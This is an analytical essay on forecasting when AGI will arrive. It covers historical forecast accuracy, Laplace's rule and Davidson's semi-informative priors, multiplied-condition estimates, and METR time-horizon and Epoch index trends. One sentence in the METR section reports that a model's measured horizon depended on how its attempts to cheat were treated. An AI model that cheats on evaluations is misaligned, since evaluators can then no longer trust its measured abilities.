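A list of things expected by 2000 also can't show whether forecasters tend to predict later arrival dates than the real ones. An innovation on the list counted as a success if it arrived before 2000 and as a miss if it didn't, but leaving out an important invention didn't lower a forecaster's score. The RAND medians are fairer in this respect, because an event can happen either well before its median date or after it.

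### Whether expertise helps

Earlier forecasters did about as well as Kahn and Wiener. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared Americans' predictions from those years with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. This is a generous standard, because a prediction that was still coming true could be decades late.

Wise found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that expertise in the particular subject made no difference. This should make us cautious about trusting a forecast of AI just because an AI researcher made it, although the forecasters of 1890 to 1940 lacked today's data and methods. People who predicted that things would stay the same were no more accurate than people who predicted change, so a forecast that AI will stall needs as much evidence as a forecast that it will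 transform the economy.

Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Someone might have foreseen the mass-produced car, for example, without foreseeing suburbs. Predicting when AI will have a particular economic effect is harder than predicting when the technology will work, because the forecaster also has to predict what people will do with it.

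### Medical forecasts

*Study to Determine the Evolution of Advances in Medical Technology* (Gordon, Mason and Truitt, 1980) collected many medical forecasts for the US Coast Guard from journals, surveys and individual experts. Each entry gives the year the forecast was made, the year the advance was expected and a rough probability, so most can now be scored. The table scores seven forecasts about diagnosis and monitoring on whether the test or device was available, or as common as predicted, by the expected year.

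| Forecast | Year made | Year expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread blood test for babies born with an underactive thyroid | 1977 | 1983 | On time |
| Simple blood test of longer-term sugar control in diabetes | 1977 | 1990 | On time |
| Ultrasound films of the beating heart | 1975 | 1990 | On time |
| Ultrasound as common as X-rays in US medicine | 1977 | 1987 | Missed |
| Reliable chemical tests for psychotic disorders | 1976 | 1985 | Not yet |
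| Routine analysis of all body fluids | 1975 | 1994 | Not yet |
| Heart and diabetes patients carry computer-monitored radio transmitters | 1975 | 1990 | Common only after 2000 |

Three of the seven came true on time, and the other four were too optimistic. These seven have fairly clear outcomes, so the share of successes may not hold for the whole collection. Gordon and colleagues based all three successful forecasts on reports of techniques that researchers were already developing or using. For instance, doctors in Pittsburgh had developed a test for thyroid deficiency, and the forecast was that other hospitals would adopt it. One of the failed forecasts depended on finding chemicals in the body that would reveal a psychotic disorder. Nobody knew then which chemicals would do so, and researchers still haven't found a reliable one.

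Some of the other forecasts are almost impossible to score. One predicted, with high probability, a cheap blood test for a predisposition to stomach ulcers by 1990. In 1982 two Australian researchers found a bacterium that turned out to cause many ulcers. Doctors can now detect the infection with a blood test, but the test doesn't measure the kind of predisposition the forecaster seems to have had in mind.

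Gordon and colleagues also include a 1977 report in which the cardiologist Ben McCallister said that artificial hearts might be developed by 2001, but that progress in transplants would make them less important. Surgeons implanted the AbioCor artificial heart in 2001, and transplants are still far more common than permanent artificial hearts. McCallister's wording was so cautious that the date could hardly have been wrong, but he predicted the limited use of artificial hearts better than the RAND panels did.

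### Kurzweil on implants and computers

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has made many predictions with dates attached about both bodies and computers, so his record should be a good test of whether one person errs in the same direction on both. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that by 2019 retinal implants would exist but have limitations, and that only a small percentage of blind people would use them. This was accurate, since the Argus II implant had reached patients by then, but it gave very poor vision and few people had one. He also predicted that paraplegic people would routinely walk and climb stairs using nerve stimulation and powered exoskeletons. Such devices exist, but most people who can't walk still use wheelchairs.

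His computing forecasts for the same year were also mixed. He was right that portable computers would be everywhere, but he expected ordinary households to be able to afford a computer that did 20 million billion calculations a second, his estimate of the human brain's speed. By Christiano's figures, a V100 chip from about that time did 50 trillion a second. Reaching the speed Kurzweil predicted would have taken 400 of these chips, each costing thousands of dollars.

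Kurzweil forecast by assuming that progress would accelerate in almost every field. In a 2001 essay he claimed that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and predicted that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year, so people's remaining years would increase as they got older. Life expectancy was actually rising by about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and it did not accelerate as he predicted. He later moved the date to 2029. His hardware forecasts at least started from an exponential trend measured over decades, whereas life expectancy had been growing roughly in a straight line.

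Judgements of Kurzweil's overall accuracy differ widely. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis reported that 86 per cent of 147 predictions were correct, counting 12 that were "essentially correct" but a year or two out. Without those 12, the figure would be 78 per cent. A critic who checked the list of predictions that Diamandis cited put it at 7 per cent. The two scores may not cover exactly the same predictions, but most of the gap must come from how strictly each grader read Kurzweil's words. Many more of his predictions come true if "routinely" can mean that a few hundred people use a device. Because graders disagree so much, we can't use his overall score to tell whether he forecast computers better than implants.

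### Forecasts of AI itself

Early forecasts of AI were often far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person could do within twenty years, which they still cannot. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Car makers also failed to deliver the driverless cars they promised around the same time.

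Other forecasts were much too pessimistic. In 1997, shortly after a computer beat the world chess champion, the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years for one to beat people at the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players 19 years later.

Professional forecasters have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a group of them to predict the best AI score on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best system at the time solved about 7 per cent of the problems. The forecasters expected about 13 per cent by June 2022, but the actual figure was 50 per cent.

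The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar error in a tournament it ran in 2022. It asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts put the chance of this happening by 2025 at about 9 per cent, and the superforecasters put it at about 2 per cent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard.

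The Forecasting Research Institute has since surveyed a larger panel, and in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) it concludes that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The survey is more useful than a few famous quotations because the institute records forecasts before anyone knows the results and doesn't choose forecasters for having been wrong. But companies train their systems to do well on the kinds of tasks in benchmarks. Experts could therefore underestimate scores for several years in a row and still be right about how soon AI will replace workers, or even expect it too soon.

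Forecasts that underestimated the pace of progress mostly concerned tests with a definite score, such as Go and mathematics problems, while many that overestimated it concerned whole jobs, such as reading medical scans or driving. This fits the distinction between capability and reliability. Chess is an exception, since it has a definite result but Simon and Newell's forecast was still 29 years too early. When a forecast was made may also matter, because AI researchers in 1958 had far less computing power than they needed and could only guess how much they would need.

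These examples are too few and too memorable to give a reliable error rate for either kind of forecast, but they do show the danger of correcting every AI forecast by the same factor. In 2022, the superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold medal was 2035, 13 years away. Someone who tripled that interval based on the artificial heart would have predicted 2061.

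## Turning base rates into a probability

A forecaster can count how often similar projects have succeeded and use that rate to calculate the chance that AI researchers will succeed in a given period. Unlike tripling an expert's forecast, this method doesn't rely on the expert's guess. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the disagreement is about what to count.

### Laplace's rule of succession

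The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed that before the first day every chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is then:

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

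This is the same as adding two imaginary trials to the record, one success and one failure, and taking the fraction of successes. After about 5,000 years of sunrises, the probability of another is 1,826,214/1,826,215.

The rule goes wrong when we know more than the record shows. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) uses the example of human survival. A ten-year-old has survived ten years out of ten, so the rule gives the child an 11/12 chance of surviving another year. It gives an 80-year-old a higher chance, 81/82, although we know that an 80-year-old is more likely to die within the year.

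Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to AGI, which he defines as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. He counted one failed trial for each year since a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field in 1956, which made 64 by 2020. The rule then gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the following year and a 20 per cent chance by 2036.

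After *n* failures and no successes, the chance of at least one success in the next *k* trials is *k*/(*n* + *k* + 1). The number of failures is the only information about AI in this formula, so the answer depends heavily on when the trials began, which nobody knows. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 7 per cent if they began with the Industrial Revolution in 1800, and 43 per cent if they began in 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable.

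Laplace's rule also gives the first trial a 50 per cent chance of success. With one trial a year, it would therefore have given the researchers of 1956 a 91 per cent chance of building AGI within ten years. If each trial lasts a month instead, the figure rises to 99 per cent, though nothing about AI has changed.

Davidson finds the same flaw in the popular idea that things will probably last about as long again as they already have. A building finished a month ago will almost certainly stand for more than another month. We know this from other buildings, and he wanted to use similar knowledge about other technologies to forecast AGI.

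### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson replaced Laplace's 50 per cent with a first-trial probability estimated from reference classes, and he calls the result a "semi-informative prior". A prior is the probability someone assigns before considering certain evidence, in this case all the evidence about how AI works and how good it has become. Davidson imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956 and heard only once a year how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI.

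If the first-trial probability is 1/*N*, the chance of success in the next *k* trials after *n* failures is:

*k* / (*N* + *n* + *k* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. Setting *N* to 300 is like starting the record with one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures, instead of one of each.

Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/300 and there have been 70 failed years, roughly the number by 2026. The chance of AGI in the next ten years is then 10/(300 + 70 + 10 − 1), or 10/379, which is 2.6 per cent. With no failed years, it would have been 10/309, or 3.2 per cent. Seventy years of failure hardly change the forecast, because a first-trial probability of 1/300 already implied that AGI would probably take centuries.

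Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not a strong reason to think it is far off. That failure is mainly evidence against the view that AGI would be easy to build. Putting the probability of AGI by 2036 well below 5 per cent requires believing that AGI was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

A low first-trial probability also makes the start date less important. If that probability is 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020, is 4.8 per cent if the trials began in 2000, 4.2 per cent if they began in 1956 and 2.3 per cent if they began in 1650. A start in 5000 BC gives only 0.2 per cent, but that treats a Bronze Age year as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, all the years before 1956 counted as only 139 modern years, and the chance rose to 3.1 per cent.

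The forecast therefore depends mostly on the first-trial probability, which Davidson estimated from four reference classes. The last column of the table shows the result of his formula for the ten years following 70 years without success.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of a research field, optimistic reading | 1/50 | 7.8% |
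| The same goals, conservative reading | 1/300 | 2.6% |
| The same goals, lower limit | 1/3,000 | 0.3% |
| Major technologies that researchers are trying to build now | Below 1/100 | Below 5.6% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 4.0% |

Davidson considers the first class the most relevant, because AI researchers are a serious scientific field with AGI as a central aim. He lists 11 ambitious goals that scientists and engineers achieved in a median of 75 years. But a list of achievements leaves out goals such as commercial fusion power, which researchers have pursued for decades without success. His preferred value of 1/300 allows for this, since it gives even odds of success only after 299 years. It is about a quarter of the value that a 75-year median would imply. Someone who thinks AGI is no harder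 than the 11 achievements, and that few comparable projects failed, should use a much higher value.

The figure for mathematical conjectures comes from AI Impacts, which found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. This class has the best data of the four, but Davidson thinks it is the least relevant because solving a conjecture is not much like building AGI. He describes all his arguments for the first-trial probability as fairly weak and says that a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

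One reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a visual guide to the method, called it useless, objecting that AGI has no clear-cut "first trial" to which a sensible probability could be assigned. Davidson's report partly answers this, because the same assumption can be stated without trials. A first-trial probability of 1/300 means a 25 per cent chance of success in the first century of work. People can judge whether that sounds right without imagining AI research as a series of coin tosses, although they still need some evidence for it.

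### Counting researchers or computing instead of years

AI research probably makes more progress towards AGI in a year with a hundred thousand researchers than in a year with a hundred. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1 per cent increase in the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI. He set the first-trial probability so that a field growing at a typical rate, which he took to be 4.3 per cent a year, would get the same forecast as before. AI research seems to have grown much faster. In his preferred source, the number of published papers rose by an average of 11.4 per cent a year over two decades.

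At that rate, one year of AI research contains about as many trials as two and a half ordinary years. In the earlier example, the 70 failed years count as about 174 failed trials, and the next ten years count as 25 trials. The chance of success is 25/(299 + 174 + 25), or 5 per cent, nearly double the 2.6 per cent from counting calendar years. Faster growth adds both past failures and future trials, but the added future trials matter more when the first-trial probability is low.

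Davidson's other measure was the computation used in the largest training run so far, with each 1 per cent increase counted as a trial. To compare computation with research, he used the study of image recognition that Cotra also used. Better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a fixed score 44-fold in seven years, about five and a half halvings, while the total amount of AI research roughly doubled. He therefore estimated that five doublings of computation equal one doubling of research. On this estimate, a tenfold increase in computation counts as about 11 ordinary years.

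Between 1956 and 2020, the price of computation fell by a factor of about 10<sup>11</sup>, and the cost of the largest training run rose from a notional $1 to $4.6 million. The computation used in the largest run therefore grew tenfold nearly 18 times, which is equivalent to about 193 ordinary years of failure. Davidson expected the price to fall another hundredfold by 2036. If spending on the largest run also reached $100 million, that would add 3.3 tenfold increases, equivalent to 37 ordinary years. The chance of AGI by 2036 would then be 37/(299 + 193 + 37), or 7 per cent, compared with 4.2 per cent from counting calendar years. If spending reached $100 billion, Davidson's figure is 13 per cent.

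He rightly called the $100 million assumption conservative. OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than that.

The choice of trial also affects how the forecast would change if investment stopped. The cumulative probability of AGI would keep rising if trials were counted in years, but if they were counted in computation, it would stop rising once training runs stopped growing.

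Davidson's estimates for AGI by 2036, made from the position at the end of 2020, were:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The central figure for computation is higher than the two worked results because he also gave weight to versions based on the brain and evolution, some of which start counting trials only very recently. He combined all three ways of counting and gave an initial probability of 10 per cent to AGI being impossible. His overall estimate of the probability of AGI was 8 per cent by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18 per cent, and 20 per cent by 2100.

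These figures are now out of date even by Davidson's own method. He calculated that if nobody had built AGI by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8 to 4.6 per cent. That correction accounts only for five more years without AGI, not for how well AI systems performed during them. He intended his estimate as a starting point for people to adjust using such evidence.

### Ten conditions multiplied together

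Davidson treats AGI as one event. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders divide it into ten conditions, estimate the probability of each given that the earlier ones hold, and multiply the probabilities. They wrote the essay for a competition run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10 and 45 per cent.

| Condition | Probability |
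|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't prevent it | 70% |
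| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% |
| Economic depression doesn't prevent it | 95% |

The product is 0.4 per cent. For roughly the same twenty years, Davidson's formula with a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives about 5 per cent, more than ten times as much.

Part of this gap comes from how AGI is defined. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and they interpret this as systems that companies have already deployed on a large scale. Their definition includes physical work, so it requires robots, while Davidson's covers only cognitive tasks. Their first two conditions, which come closest to measuring capability alone, have a joint probability of 24 per cent. Someone who quotes 0.4 per cent as the chance that AGI will exist by 2043 is therefore treating a forecast of adoption as a forecast of capability.

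The essay relies partly on a lack of precedent. Nobody knows how to write the algorithms, robots still fail at basic tasks after decades of work, and the transistor has no real successor. We would also have to build factories and power stations far faster than we do today. These are good reasons to doubt each condition. But every new technology lacks a precedent in some respect, so we also need to know how often people have overcome such obstacles. Davidson's reference classes are meant to estimate this.

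The lowest probability, for running costs, depends on how much computation the brain does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, at least 100,000 times the middle value that Cotra took from Carlsmith. They think today's hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain and will improve no more than a hundredfold in 15 years. If Carlsmith is closer to the truth, most of this obstacle disappears. But raising this probability from 16 to 80 per cent would bring the overall probability to only 2 per cent, because nine other conditions must also be met.

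Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low result. Even if every condition had an 80 per cent chance, the product would be 11 per cent. They say this could be unfair if the conditions are related or if there are routes to AGI that avoid some of them.

The chance that several conditions all hold can depend heavily on whether they are independent. Suppose there are ten conditions, each with a 50 per cent chance of holding. If they are independent, the chance that all ten hold is about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose AGI is equally likely to be an easy problem or a hard one, and each condition has a 90 per cent chance of holding if it is easy and a 10 per cent chance if it is hard. Each condition still has a 50 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all ten hold is now about 17 per cent.

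Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they already allow for this, because each of their estimates assumes that the earlier conditions hold. For example, they expect a world close to AGI to build chip factories much faster and to face a higher risk of war and regulation. This method is correct but hard to carry out. By the fourth condition, the forecaster has to imagine a world with AGI that learns faster than people and works for less than $25 an hour, then judge how long that world would take to build good robots. They still give this condition only 60 per cent. Someone who thinks millions of cheap artificial engineers would solve robotics quickly would give a much higher figure.

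They answer the concern about other routes by saying that their conditions are generic and don't assume any particular algorithm. That is true of only some of the conditions. An AI system that learned a skill slowly could still replace many workers if it started learning early enough, because its owner could then copy it. War could also speed up AI, as it did nuclear weapons, but the table includes only the chance that war prevents it.

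Davidson also tried dividing AGI into independent parts. He kept the chance of success in the first hundred years at about 25 per cent and assumed nothing about how many parts researchers had already finished. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2 per cent to 5.4 per cent with two parts and to 6.9 per cent with a hundred. Success in the first few decades became less likely, so more of the fixed 25 per cent fell in later decades. Dividing a goal into parts doesn't by itself lower its estimated probability. The low result for 2043 comes from the probabilities that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assign to the parts and from their view that no part is certain.

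Allyn-Feuer and Sanders both have forecasting experience, and Sanders has done well in several tournaments. Allyn-Feuer lists among his successes a 2016 prediction that self-driving cars limited to a certain area would be neither on the market nor close to it by 2021. But Waymo launched publicly in Phoenix in 2020, so he arguably underestimated progress.

### False alarms

Another argument for long timelines is that most announced breakthroughs fail outside the laboratory, so an impressive AI result most likely will too. Advanced artificial hands have often failed this way, and self-driving cars did for years.

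The strength of the argument depends on how often such results would appear even if AGI were far away. A history of false alarms is therefore a reason to adjust a forecast only slightly, but still to adjust it. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5 per cent chance of arriving within ten years, and a company then demonstrates an impressive new system. If such a demonstration was certain with AGI near and 90 per cent likely otherwise, the forecast should rise only to 5.5 per cent. If it was 50 per cent likely otherwise, the forecast should rise to 9.5 per cent.

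In *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018), Tobias Baumann applies similar reasoning to opinions. Some people will believe that AGI is near even if it isn't, as they did during earlier periods of excitement about AI, so he considers how many we would expect to believe it if they were wrong and if they were right. In late 2018, he thought, with some doubt, that somewhat more people believed it than we would expect if they were wrong. He also thought that fewer believed it than we would expect if they were right.

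Sarma and colleagues report that in surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median predicted date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer. But opinion could also shift like this during a wave of excitement that ended in disappointment, so it is hard to say how much this should change the forecast.

The false-alarm argument also weakens as announcements accumulate. If 20 independent announcements each have a 5 per cent chance of being a true breakthrough, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them is. Failures outside the laboratory are a reason to doubt that a new system is reliable, but not to doubt that it did what its makers demonstrated.

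### How much probability ignorance deserves

Baumann disagrees with people who give AGI a 10 per cent chance within ten years simply because nobody knows enough to rule it out. He argues that the same reasoning would give 10 per cent to advanced nanotechnology, a major nuclear catastrophe and the collapse of the world's financial system. If there were 30 such events, all independent, the chance of at least one happening within ten years would be 96 per cent. He thinks history shows that drastic events are much rarer than this, and that a forecaster with no better information should therefore give each of them far less than 10 per cent.

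The objection works against a figure based on ignorance alone, but less well against one based on specific evidence, because few other drastic events have a large and growing industry trying to bring them about. The events may also be related. If AGI led quickly to nanotechnology, the two would tend to arrive together, and the chance of at least one happening would be lower than the calculation suggests.

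Davidson built a similar check into his method. He supposed that researchers were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020 and that, on average, fewer than 0.5 of them would arrive within ten years, so he wanted a first-trial probability below 1/100. A commenter on Davidson's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggests that the same prior should apply to other technologies, including mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality, and medicine that extends life faster than people age. Anyone who finds an 8 per cent chance by 2036 absurd for these technologies but reasonable for AGI should be able to explain what makes AGI different.

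Baumann expected steady progress because machines such as cars and computers had improved steadily when companies invested heavily in them, and he saw no AI result since 2016 that brought AGI much closer. He put the chance of AGI within ten years at no more than 1 to 2 per cent. His forecast runs to late 2028, so it can't be scored yet. His argument from the recent pace of AI research is now more out of date than his argument from ignorance, which doesn't depend on what AI can do.

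### Choosing the reference class

Baumann compared AI with cars and computers, and Davidson compared it with scientific fields that achieved their aims. Someone who already expects slow progress can choose artificial organs, and someone who already expects fast progress can choose software. Each choice is defensible because AGI belongs to all these classes, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which to use. This difficulty, known as the reference class problem, can change the result considerably: Davidson's own classes give probabilities from 0.3 to 7.8 per cent for the same ten years.

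Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether AGI will transform society are mostly of this kind. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect a profound change, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will bring one. They say the two camps differ less about the technology than about how technology has changed in the past. The camps disagree about whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what path technology follows over the long term.

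The disagreement over AI's long-term path is about which reference class AI belongs to. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology improves quickly for a while and then levels off, but argues that a new technology takes over each time, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. A sceptic can accept the same history but treat today's AI as a single technology and expect it to level off.

Fisher and Severini also describe an early example of a badly chosen trend. In the 1900s, the historian Henry Adams derived a general law of acceleration from the rate at which coal production doubled, and extended it to human thought. He predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

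Their conclusion comes from reading what people on each side have written, so it doesn't measure how much of the disagreement each cause explains. Some disputes are clearly technical, such as the one over how many operations a brain performs. But Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines, so technical knowledge alone evidently doesn't settle the matter.

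One remedy is to average over several classes, giving more weight to those that seem more relevant, and to update the weights as evidence comes in. If a forecaster in 1956 gave equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000, then 64 years without AGI would reduce the weight on 1/10 to 7 per cent and raise the weight on 1/1,000 to 56 per cent. The chance of AGI by 2036 would be 5.4 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent if the weights had stayed equal. Averaging prevents a single class from determining the result, but forecasters can still influence it through their choice of classes. For example, entering artificial hearts, hands and eyes as three classes instead of one gives slow medical devices three times the weight.

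Another remedy is to choose past cases that faced the same obstacles as AI. This makes it harder to pick a convenient class, since the forecaster has to name an obstacle and show that it applies to both AI and the past case. But each added requirement leaves fewer cases to count, and people who disagree about what limits AI will still choose different cases.

Testing the classes on the past would be more convincing than either remedy. Davidson proposed collecting the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important and checking how well his method would have predicted them. The inventions RAND's panels listed in 1964 would also be suitable, because the panels chose them before anyone knew which would succeed. If a quarter of the most ambitious ones had arrived within 50 years, the first-trial probability for that class would be about 1/151, roughly twice Davidson's preferred value.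 Before looking up the results, researchers would have to decide which inventions were as ambitious as AGI.

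## What direct measurements of AI progress add

Forecasters can now use AI's own performance record to judge which past technologies it resembles. Someone who expected AI to develop as slowly as artificial hands did should become less confident if AI systems keep getting much better every year.

### Time horizons

The best-known record comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. It measures a system's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. AI systems attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. We can write such a curve as:

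Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, and *b* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, which the AI system usually finishes several times faster than a person.

Most AI tests can't provide a long record of progress because systems soon get nearly full marks. Sarma and colleagues report that this often happens within two years of a test's release. Task length gives easy and hard tests a common scale. This let METR put GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, on the same chart as a system that writes complex programs, as Second Thoughts explains in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*.

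In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and remeasured 14 models. The table shows how the 50 per cent horizons of four of them changed.

| Model | Released | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
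| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

On the new tasks, the horizon of the best models had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and every 131 days since 2023. Since 2019, it had doubled about every 196 days, a figure that uses the old results for the earliest models. The horizon grows 3.6-fold a year at the slowest of these rates and 17-fold at the fastest.

Part of this acceleration came from the choice of tasks. On the old tasks, largely the same models showed a doubling time of 109 days since 2024. Measurements are also least certain for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that should take a person at least eight hours, and relied on estimates for the rest. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from under three hours to more than twelve.

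METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon was at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. If a system succeeds at almost every task, it fails too rarely for METR to estimate where its success rate falls to half. In June, METR (2026) found that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat.

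METR published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), relying on a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the update added much longer tasks. The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. But no model reached the human standard on work that required judgement and had no easily checked answer.

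### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one number, so that models can be compared even if they were given different tests. GPT-4 scored about 126, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167.

Epoch estimates that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI calculates its own version of the index and gets 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on how OpenAI's researchers use AI.

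The technology writer Ramez Naam cites an Epoch rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. By this rule, 14 points a year implies a doubling every 4.3 months and 16.4 points implies one every 3.7 months, close to METR's latest figure. The agreement is reassuring, but the two measures are not independent, because both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark and the rule itself comes from comparing them.

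### Why the units don't match

We learn little from comparing these rates with those for other technologies, because the quantities are so different. A horizon that grows 3.6-fold a year does improve by 260 per cent a year, which is more than the fastest rate that Singh and colleagues estimated from patents.

When the price of solar panels halves, a buyer gets the same electricity capacity for half the money, but a doubled time horizon doesn't give anyone twice as much of anything in particular. A two-hour programming task may be worth ten times as much as a one-hour task, or less. If the second hour only repeats the first, the longer task may also be no harder for an AI system.

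Measures of duration can also make slow technologies look fast. An artificial heart kept a patient alive for 64 hours in 1969, and another, implanted in 1982, kept Barney Clark alive for 112 days. That is a 42-fold increase, or a doubling every two and a half years. By this measure the artificial heart improved by about 32 per cent a year, faster than most technologies, even though it was famously disappointing during that period.

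The Epoch index has an arbitrary zero point, like the Celsius scale, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 doesn't make it 11 per cent better than GPT-5. We can tell whether the score has risen faster or slower than before, but we can't convert the rise into a percentage improvement to compare with batteries or DNA sequencing.

Neither measure includes cost, which is the basis of most records for other technologies. An AI system might do longer tasks partly because its users spend more on running it. At OpenAI, the median researcher used about $2,400 of AI agents' work a day in October 2026, up from $1,500 in September. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder describes as a way to calculate when AI agents become more expensive than people. A long record of this measure would be easier to compare with the history of other technologies, but none exists yet.

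### Choosing between a slow class and a fast one

Forecasters can still use the measurements without converting the units, by asking how surprising such rapid progress would be if AI belonged to a slow class of technologies. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that AI is slow and a 10 per cent chance that it is fast. They also think a slow technology would have only a 1 per cent chance of showing several years of rapid doubling, while a fast one would have a 50 per cent chance.

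The probability that AI is slow and shows this pattern is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009. The probability that it is fast and shows the pattern is 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. Since the pattern has appeared, the probability that AI is fast is 0.05/(0.009 + 0.05), or about 85 per cent. A forecaster who was quite confident that AI was slow should now be fairly confident that it is fast.

The result depends mainly on the 1 per cent chance given to a slow technology showing several years of rapid doubling. If that chance were 10 per cent, the probability for "fast" would be only 36 per cent. The right figure depends on what "slow" means. If it means that performance improves by a few per cent a year, years of rapid doubling should be very rare. But if it means taking decades to reach the goal, rapid early progress is more common, as with cochlear implants before their scores levelled off.

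A forecaster also shouldn't treat the time horizon and the Epoch index as independent evidence, because they largely measure the same progress. Counting both in full, each as 50 times as likely if AI is fast, would raise the probability that it is fast to 99.6 per cent, but the second result should add much less than the first.

Even if we were certain that AI progress has been fast so far, we still wouldn't know when AI will reach a given level of capability. The table shows how long it would take to get from a time horizon of 40 hours to three longer ones, at METR's latest doubling time and at the average since 2019.

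| Length of task | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work (170 hours) | 8 months | 14 months |
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | 20 months | 37 months |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 39 months | 71 months |

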